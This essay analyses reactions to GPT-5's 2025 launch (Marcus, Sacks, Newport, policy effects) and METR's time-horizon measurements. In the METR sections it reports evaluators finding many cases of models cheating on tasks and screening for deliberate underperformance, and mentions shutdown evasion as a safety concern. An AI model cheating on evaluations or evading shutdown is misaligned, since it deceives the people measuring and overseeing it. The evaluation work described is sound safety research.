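Within days of the launch, commentators and officials were citing GPT-5 as evidence about AI as a whole. Some argued that progress was reaching a ceiling and that models would not improve much for a while. Others argued that events had disproved fears of a rapid take-off, in which an AI improves itself so fast that its developer leaves all others behind. A person could hold one view without the other. Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of the ceiling view, still thought AGI might arrive in 8 to 15 years. David Sacks, the White House adviser who declared the take-off story wrong, praised the "strong improvement" he saw in the models.

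### Marcus's case against scaling

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had argued since at least 2022 that scaling up models would not by itself lead to AGI. He published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* on 9 August, two days after the launch. The essay partly celebrates his having been right, and it mixes complaints about OpenAI with claims about the whole field.

Marcus began with OpenAI's promises. Altman had joked in September 2023 that AGI "has been achieved internally", and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build it. Marcus added that many people seemed to expect GPT-5 to be AGI. Altman had not promised that, and according to Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models*, he was quick to tell reporters that it was not AGI. But he had spent two years giving people reasons to hope, and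 a caveat at a press briefing probably reached few of them.

Marcus then listed mistakes like those earlier models had made. Mathieu Acher, whom he relies on for chess tests, confirmed that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of the game, and a professor at Tufts University sent him an example of the model getting confused while discussing a simple chess problem. Other people found errors in reading and summarising. When Marcus used the model for about an hour, it got several of his questions right but did very badly on images. Some of GPT-5's defenders replied that it still used an older model to draw pictures, which Marcus thought a poor excuse for a supposedly "fully multimodal" system. His complaint about the product is fair, but if the defenders were right, the bad pictures are weak evidence about the new language model.

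He also thought GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A University of Edinburgh article, *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, compared the two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on scientific and other subjects. GPT-5 scored 42%, and Grok 4 reportedly scored 44%.

The essay's most fundamental argument concerns distribution shift. A model may do well on new examples that resemble its training data and badly on those that don't. For example, a program trained only on three-digit sums may fail on six-digit ones, though the same rules of addition apply. Marcus had argued in 1998 that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend a general rule beyond their training examples. In the week of the launch, researchers at Arizona State University described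 the written-out reasoning of language models as "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. Marcus concluded that the weakness he had found in 1998 remained, and that it explained why Grok, Claude and Gemini had the same problems as GPT-5.

He concluded from this that pure scaling will not lead to AGI. He wants researchers to try neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. A neurosymbolic chess program would keep a record of the board and the legal moves instead of inferring them from text. He also wrote that "AGI in 2027" was marketing.

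| Marcus's premise | What it concerns | How far the GPT-5 launch supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raised hopes of AGI | OpenAI's conduct | Well, though Altman said GPT-5 was not AGI |
| GPT-5 makes the same kinds of mistake as earlier models | The product | Well for unusual questions, less so for ordinary ones |
| GPT-5 is hardly ahead of its rivals | The product and OpenAI's position | Well |
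| Language models generalise poorly beyond their training | The method | Somewhat; the main evidence comes from elsewhere |
| Scaling alone will not produce AGI | The method | Weakly, because GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5 |
| AGI by 2027 is very unlikely | The timing of AGI | Somewhat |

### Where the argument is weak

Marcus repeated much of this on 3 September in a New York Times essay headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking" (excerpted in Simanaitis (2025), *Rethinking A.I. Part 1*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025). He objected especially to the claim that GPT-5 "couldn't count reliably", because the evidence was a single example designed to make the model fail. The mathematician Daniel Litt agreed that the best models can still give bad answers to basic questions, but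 thought Marcus's passage would mislead readers about how good the models are at mathematics.

This dispute involves two different questions. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-5 needs to know how often it fails on the questions people really ask, which a trick question that someone hunted for doesn't show. Marcus wants to know whether the model has learned the general rule, and one strange failure is evidence about that, because a person who understands counting can still count when the question is worded oddly. His examples are therefore better evidence about the method than about the product, although many of his readers probably took them mainly as evidence about the product.

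Even as evidence about the method, failures outside a model's training distribution leave a gap in Marcus's argument, because a developer can widen that distribution by training the model on more kinds of task. The disagreement is over how far this can go, and GPT-5 does not settle it. If the world keeps producing situations that no training covers, Marcus is right and progress will stall well short of AGI. If companies can train models on most economically valuable work, the weakness may remain but matter much less.

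Marcus also wrote in the Times that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the essay never mentioned that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus called this intellectually dishonest. He said that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, the model he was comparing it with, and that if OpenAI had not scaled it up, this was even more reason to think the company knew that scaling had reached diminishing returns. The second answer is better, but it changes the argument by inferring the state of the technology from a company's choice. OpenAI had other reasons for that choice, such as time and the cost of serving hundreds of millions of users, so this answer cannot support the word "decisively".

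Marcus published *OpenAI's Waterloo?* about a week after his first essay. In it he cites a survey that gives his view of scaling better support, finding that the vast majority of academic AI researchers doubted scaling would get all the way to AGI. The survey did not depend on GPT-5, so it would have been just as relevant if the launch had gone well.

Marcus's 2022 essay was titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and Mowshowitz invites readers to compare GPT-5 with what was available that year. But in August 2025 Marcus defined hitting a wall as making real progress on some dimensions while being "stuck in place on others". Under that definition, the improvement since 2022 does not refute him, but his claim also no longer gives much reason to expect that models will stop getting more useful.

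Marcus's position on timing was more moderate than the headline of the Times essay. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked about people who expect AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement", and called four years "awfully unlikely". Counting from September 2025, his range runs from 2033 to 2040. Mowshowitz, if pressed for a number, would pick 2031 and hold it loosely. One of the most prominent sceptics and one of his sharpest critics were only a few years apart, but the Times essay gave no range, and its readers could easily have assumed the gap was decades.

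### Refinement, and the press's change of mood

Some reviewers made a narrower claim than Marcus. Grace Huckins wrote in MIT Technology Review that GPT-5 was above all a refined product. Understanding AI's *Is GPT-5 a phenomenal success* argues that OpenAI had nothing that could meet the expectations attached to the name GPT-5, so it used the name for a reboot of ChatGPT. Such reviews assess the product and are compatible with fast or slow progress elsewhere. *How GPT-5 surprised me*, a column in the Oman Observer, grants that GPT-5 advanced the frontier only slightly and blames OpenAI's rapid releases for the lack of shock, but still describes the model as a leap in what it feels like to use AI.

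Much of the press went further. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* Marcus collected examples from CNN, Futurism, The New Yorker and The Wall Street Journal, along with the consultancy Gartner's forecast of a "trough of disillusionment". He wrote that within a week the world had realized how much Altman had overpromised.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, made the fullest version of the ceiling argument in The New Yorker. His own summary, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, attributes the leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training larger models on more text. Some time after GPT-4, he writes, companies kept scaling but saw diminishing returns. From the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training, whose gains he considers narrower. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The resulting models, in his account, had rising benchmark scores but lacked "the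 large leaps in practical capabilities we once expected". He asked whether the AI people were using was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

Newport's argument about the method is more careful than Marcus's because he gives post-training some credit, but his claim about pre-training is its weak point. In an interview broadcast by NSPR (2025) on 23 August, he said that progress after GPT-4 "fell off that curve", referring to a 2020 paper's curve relating a model's size to its performance. GPT-4.5 seems to have stayed roughly on that curve, and companies that paused because of the cost have not shown that a later, better-funded step would fail.

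The claim about usefulness has weaker support. In the summary, Newport relies on Marcus, who told him that he did not hear many companies saying that 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. This is the impression of one person who was already committed to the conclusion. Marcus then cited Newport's article as a sign that The New Yorker had "landed firmly on team Marcus", so the two are not independent sources.

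The comments under Newport's post show why impressions differed so much. One specialist found ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in their field, but their employer allowed only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. After another reader promised a huge improvement from GPT-5 Thinking, the specialist tried it on a puzzle from work. The answer was possibly better but full of confident nonsense, and the model then gave invented references. A software engineer reported that the models could write code with popular tools but made things up about less common ones. Both cases look like distribution shift, since obscure subjects supply little training text. Another reader said reasoning models had made them much more productive at work, so Newport's picture was quite wrong for them, though fairly accurate for the specialist.

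Another commenter noted that the title refers to AI, while the argument is about large language models. Other kinds of AI might keep advancing even if language models stalled. Marcus would agree, since he expects AGI to come from another approach.

Forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which was some reason for caution about claims in August 2025 that AI had hit a ceiling. Mowshowitz cites forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022. Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google both reached that level in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5's launch. Reasoning training works unusually well in mathematics, so the result does not show that AI was improving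 as quickly in every area, but it is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

Newport's question had an answer within a year in at least one field, software security. By June 2026, senior White House officials were worried about Anthropic's model Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*.

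### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

On 9 August, the day Marcus published his essay, Sacks posted a piece of about 600 words on X titled "A best case scenario for AI?". Sacks was a technology investor, a host of the podcast All-In and, at the time, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the text on the blog Marginal Revolution in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*.

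Sacks criticised what he called the "Doomer" narratives, the warnings of people who believe that advanced AI could destroy or overpower humanity. By his account, they predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that instead the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, companies kept leapfrogging one another with each release, and models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics and personality, with none becoming all-knowing.

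He added that people and AI were dividing the work. He said models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals. They needed context and heavy prompting, and a person had to verify the output and repeat the process before it had business value. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks was pleased by this because he feared concentrated power more than he feared machines. He thought the most likely dystopia was one in which corporations and the state combined their power and used AI for censorship and control, and that five strong American companies would make this harder. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80-90% of the ability at 10-20% of the cost. He called the situation "Goldilocks", but warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also cautioned that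 Google came to dominate internet search after that market had already seemed settled.

Cowen's endorsement differed from most comment on the launch because he liked the model. He wrote that he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5, but that it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. He saw it as good but ordinary progress, and neither his argument nor Sacks's depended on the model being a failure.

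In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser for AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

### What clustering proves

Sacks's central inference is valid but limited. If one company had already achieved a rapid take-off, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. They did keep overtaking it, so no rapid take-off had happened by August 2025, though hardly anyone had claimed that one had.

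The people Sacks was criticising predict that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, progress may accelerate sharply and whoever gets there first may pull away. They too would expect close competition before that point. Sacks's own remark that models cannot set goals and need constant human checking confirms that AI had not reached it. This fourth observation therefore weakens his first two, because the prediction cannot be tested while people must still prompt and verify everything.

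Public releases are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because a company may not have released its best model. OpenAI already had an unreleased reasoning model that had won gold at the mathematical Olympiad. In *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of fast progress, the leading company tells the government about its AGI but does not immediately release it to the public.

Specialisation is the weakest of Sacks's observations, because GPT-5 was mainly meant to combine fast answers and long reasoning in one product, which is a step towards a generalist. Leapfrogging is also evidence of progress, since companies can overtake one another every few months only if the models keep getting better. Mowshowitz agreed that the competition was closer than one would have expected, with three major laboratories each having the best model at various times. But he said that nobody serious would still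 use a model from the start of the year except for highly esoteric purposes.

Krishnan's claim is about when AGI will arrive, so a weak GPT-5 bears on it more directly, though how strongly depends on the dates in question. Hypothetically, someone in July 2025 might have given a 5% chance to AGI within a year, 45% to AGI in the nine years after that, and 50% to a later date or never. A modest GPT-5 would have been unlikely if AGI was less than a year away, since OpenAI would probably have had something more striking to sell, but quite likely in the other two cases.

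| When AGI arrives | Belief before the launch | Chance of a modest GPT-5 in that case | Belief after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 5% | 20% | 1.4% |
| In one to ten years | 45% | 70% | 43.4% |
| Later or never | 50% | 80% | 55.2% |

The chance of AGI within a year falls by almost three-quarters, while the chance within ten years falls only from 50% to about 45%. Other people would choose other figures, but the pattern holds if a modest product in 2025 is nearly as likely when AGI arrives in 2031 as when it arrives in 2045.

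Mowshowitz reached a similar judgement without the arithmetic. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" means within six months or perhaps a year, but plainly wrong if it means years rather than decades, which is the sense that matters for policy. He compared the view to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great-power war had been a false alarm.

Some people did hold the view Krishnan was criticizing. On 31 August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a very powerful AI system was still on track and could be built by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if that happened. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the true figure at about 40%. That missed forecast was better evidence against the shortest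 timelines than anything about GPT-5, because Amodei had actually made the prediction and given it a date.

### The replies, and the best answer to them

Mowshowitz called the episode a "reverse DeepSeek moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a good but not exceptional reasoning model, and many people panicked that China had caught up. He argued that in August OpenAI released one of the best models available but botched the launch so badly that Washington made the opposite mistake. He worried that officials would stop preparing for AGI because one company had a bad week.

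Hashim's reply, *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer, put more of the blame on OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman had told Congress that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. Hashim agreed, and thought that GPT-4, o1 and o3 had taught policymakers how fast the field was moving. OpenAI then gave its most famous name to what he considered a refinement, broke the router, and prompted talk of an AI slowdown. He pointed out that GPT-5's result on METR's measure of task length fitted the existing trend. He feared that people like Sacks would get "a false sense of security".

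Both replies are persuasive about AGI within ten years and less so about the take-off. A defender of Sacks could say that if one company is going to run away with the lead, there should be signs of it before the take-off. If AI already helps its makers build better AI, the company with the best model should gain a small advantage each year, and the gap should widen. Instead the gap had narrowed. GPT-4 had no equal when it came out, but two and a half years later Sacks could count five American companies at the frontier. If the theory predicts nothing before the take-off itself, nobody can find out that it is wrong, and people who use it to call for costly regulation owe the public a better argument.

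The usual answer is that in 2025 AI contributed too little to AI research for the advantage to build up. That is plausible, and it makes the disagreement testable. If models came to do a large share of the research and the leading companies still stayed within a few months of one another, Sacks would have been right about the take-off for the right reason. If one company pulled steadily ahead, their closeness in 2025 would look like a sign that the take-off had not yet begun. GPT-5 again left the leading companies close together, which counts slightly in Sacks's favour.

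Sacks's argument about jobs is similar. He was right that a person had to check the models' work. METR reported the same month that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use without changes. But he concluded from the checking that models needed in 2025 that predictions of job loss were overhyped, and those predictions concerned later years.

### Did the launch change policy?

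Mowshowitz wrote that the dismissal of near-term AGI now seemed to be "an official White House position". Hashim expected that policymakers would pick up the idea of a slowdown and that conversations about preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent. The dates fit poorly with these claims about influence.

Sacks held his view before GPT-5 was released. On All-In in May 2025, he accepted that an AI beyond human control and widespread job loss were legitimate worries, but said that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece that admires him. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before the launch. The plan, which Krishnan helped design, aimed to roll back regulation and build data centres faster.

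In that week's most important decision, Trump agreed to let the American companies Nvidia and AMD export AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales. The administration seems to have favored such exports before GPT-5 launched, although a White House that expected AGI soon might have guarded the chips more closely. Transformer mentioned reports that the White House's technology policy staff had not vetted the proposal. Mowshowitz argued that the administration had already decided to pursue market share for American chips and was using GPT-5 as its latest talking point, which seems right.

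GPT-5's muted reception may still have slowed any change of mind. Nobody can know what Congress would have done if the launch had been a success, and a mood can delay a hearing or a bill without leaving a record. The effect, if there was one, did not last. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and some in the administration began to reconsider the light-touch approach. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days.

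Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, and access returned about three weeks later. By autumn, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Democrats won Congress in November and planned further legislation. That month Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

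One strong model with an obvious use in cyberattacks influenced the government more than GPT-5's reception had. This opposite case also supports Hashim's original point, because officials did learn from what a released model could do.

### Sacks and Krishnan in 2026

Krishnan's actions in office were more cautious than his post. In May 2026 he was part of the team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government examine their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. The next month he announced that he was leaving. His farewell post, in Mint's *Who is Sriram Krishnan?*, named energy, data centres and a clear path for Americans to benefit from AI as the issues ahead, and spoke of a "front-row seat" to the technology's challenges and opportunities. He planned to build an institution to work on them.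 Doubting that AGI is close is compatible with wanting to inspect a model that might help an attacker, though the inspections he helped to arrange are based on the expectation that each new model may be dangerous in new ways.

Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar in March 2026 but kept his influence. He persuaded Trump to delay the June order for some weeks, arguing that a voluntary system could become a requirement to get the government's permission. His main opponent was now Anthropic, which he had accused in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it used fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In August 2026 he called a proposed federal regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

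David Sacks hardly changed his tone on AGI fears. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in September (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In early October he attacked Bill Gates for warning that AI could kill a billion people, and questioned whether any regulation could work (Terzo, 2026, *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*).

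His view of the technology had changed more than his politics. In August 2025 he had called AGI overhyped. On All-In on 7 November 2026, he predicted that Democrats would require official approval for every frontier model and use that requirement to build a censorship regime that was "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here". In a clip that circulated on 1 December, he said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he said seemed "like a recipe for Frankenstein".

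Sacks expressed the fear of state control in his Goldilocks post, but the fear of a disobedient superintelligence is close to the one he dismissed there. He might answer that he objects to how one company trains its model, and that other companies could avoid the danger by training theirs differently. Many of the people he called Doomers would also object to how that company trains its model.

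## How long a task GPT-5 could complete: METR's measurements

Hashim supported his claim that GPT-5 was on trend with a graph that, he wrote in Transformer, many observers consider the most important measure of AI progress. The graph comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. METR does this mainly for safety, to get early warning of systems that could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire resources and evade shutdown.

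METR tested GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written-out reasoning suggested it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating. Unlike most of OpenAI's launch scores, METR's result came from outside the company, though METR was not fully independent of OpenAI. In November 2025, METR tested a later OpenAI model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal team had to approve the report. METR says the legal review did not change its conclusions.

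### From human hours to a curve

METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and times them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent a total of 2,529 hours on their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length.

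The AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR plots the success rate against task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

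In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^β. Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes, and together these imply a β of about 0.83. The rest of the curve follows:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
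|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, though people often take it for the time a model can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varied from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, breaks down the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

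### One model, two sets of numbers

tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of posts on the forum LessWrong, listed METR's figures in launch week. GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous best. METR had tested GPT-5 Thinking, so the figure does not apply to ChatGPT users whose messages the router sent to the fast model.

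In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and published new estimates. An early version of a model's horizon can therefore differ a lot from a later one, although the model itself is the same:

| 50% time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

(The old values here come from the January comparison and are a minute or two above the launch figures.)

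METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Some of the old tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, but this had little effect on its estimates, which changed mostly because of the tasks and chance variation between runs. Estimates for recent models tended to rise with the new set, GPT-5's most of all, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

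Comparisons that mix the two sets of figures are meaningless and can support opposite conclusions. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with o3's launch figure, 214 minutes against 92, makes it look as if the horizon more than doubled in under four months. Comparing GPT-5's launch figure with o3's new one, 137 minutes against 121, gives a gain of 13%, which looks like stagnation.

Even the 214-minute estimate is out of date, because in March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to GPT-5, its horizon on the new tasks would be about 171 minutes.

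### Was GPT-5 on trend?

METR's main finding is that the horizons of the best models grow exponentially, so their pace is naturally described by a doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3. Between the two models, the horizon on the old tasks grew from 92 to 137 minutes, a factor of 1.49, which implies a doubling time of about 197 days. On the new tasks it grew by a factor of 1.77, which implies a doubling time of about 137 days.

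| Doubling time in days | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From o3 to GPT-5 | 197 | 137 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the old tasks, progress from o3 to GPT-5 matches the long-run trend almost exactly, which supports Hashim. But on both sets of tasks it was much slower than METR's trend since 2024, so a sceptic could fairly say that GPT-5 was on trend only compared with the slower trend. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was itself above the long-run trend, so a defender could still argue that GPT-5, having improved on o3 at the long-run pace, was ahead of schedule.

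A comparison of two models can't settle this. If METR's new estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were each off by 10%, in opposite directions, the doubling time could be anywhere from 103 to 206 days. That range includes the trends since 2019 and since 2023 and stops only a little short of the 89 days since 2024, and the real uncertainty is far more than 10%. The old set also had few tasks of the length that mattered for GPT-5. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. The doubling time also depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. Its 25% lead over Grok 4, which was only a month old, works out to a doubling time of roughly three months.

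Much of the error is shared across models, however. If METR chooses hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out lower, so a comparison between two models on the same tasks is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Thomas Kwa, the method's lead author, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He was most confident in the long-run slope. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique, similarly argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over short periods.

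Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is more informative than comparing it with o3, because the time between releases was much longer. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old tasks and 3.5 on the new ones, so GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. Over the 29 months between the releases, that is a doubling every five or six months. On this kind of work, GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4, though some people called it a small step.

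The multiples exaggerate the gain somewhat. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was within that range, while those of o3 and GPT-5 were beyond it. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the curve looked almost identical to METR's.

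The 80% horizon is better evidence for the sceptics. In the launch-week figures, it was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5 (26 in METR's November report). At that rate it would double in about a year, compared with 204 days for the long-run trend in 80% horizons. But the interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes. Kwa also warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit both ends of the range separately. When METR tried other reasonable curves, some doubled the 80% horizons of recent models.

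One reader of tdko's post took the 80% figure as strong evidence against a projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027* but said the projection was a simplified version of the forecast. He thought the figure did not strongly contradict the central path of the full model.

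GPT-5's horizon is strong evidence against the idea that progress had suddenly stopped. If progress had stopped after o3, GPT-5 should have scored about the same as o3 on the same tasks, but its horizon was about 50% longer on one set and about 75% longer on the other. A gradual slowdown is harder to rule out, because the measurements would look much the same if the doubling time had lengthened from four months to seven in the summer of 2025.

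### Why users might not notice

A user could expect GPT-5 to fail about one in five half-hour software tasks, and would have to check every result to find the failures. Kwa points out that some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. METR cannot measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because that would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of faults.

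The tasks are also nearly all about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's November 2025 report mentions AI systems that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A teacher or novelist who tried GPT-5 in August had little reason to expect the gain that METR measured.

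The people METR timed started each task without prior context, like a newly hired contractor. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. If that ratio held more widely, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who knew the project well.

Another problem with automatic marking is that a program can check whether code works but not whether anyone would want to keep it. Five days after GPT-5's launch, METR's *Research Update* (2025) described a small test of this. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, 18 issues that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would predict.

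The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could be added to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. By that estimate the model still saved some work, but it is a rough guess by people who had not written the original code, and it leaves out the time needed to find the faults.

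This evidence comes from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR used a basic set-up that better instructions might have improved, and did not test GPT-5. In a larger study from March 2026, four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many of the rejections were for code that did not work properly rather than for style. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) cautions that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

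METR looked into this because of a randomised trial it ran earlier in 2025. Experienced developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. They thought the tools made them faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well, and it is hard to reconcile with models that could do hour-long tasks half the time. METR's explanation is that the automatic tests capture only part of the job.

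It is unclear whether models are improving as quickly at work that a program can't mark, such as documentation. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can mark, so training could lengthen the measured horizon faster than it makes models useful. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence against this worry. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear feedback and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidy ones. Usefulness would then lag behind the benchmark, but by a steady amount. All of those tasks were still marked automatically, so they could not show whether documentation was getting better. GPT-5 could therefore fit the trend even if everyday use improved more slowly, and many of the people who were disappointed in August were judging it only by everyday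 use.

### The models after GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, reached 2 hours 42 minutes on the old tasks in November 2025, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR called this an "on-trend improvement". The result fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, well within the uncertainty of both.

METR's estimate for that model depended heavily on judgement. Its reviewers found 14 attempts in which the model had cheated and counted them as failures, which lowered the horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon by about 28% for both that model and GPT-5. METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so leaving them out could only raise the horizon. The comparison between the two models still held, but either model's horizon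 could shift by half an hour or more.

The same report included an aggressive projection, meant as an upper limit for safety planning, in which OpenAI's models reached a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close in February, with a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours on the new tasks. That was about 3.4 times GPT-5's 214 minutes some six months earlier, or a doubling every three and a half months.

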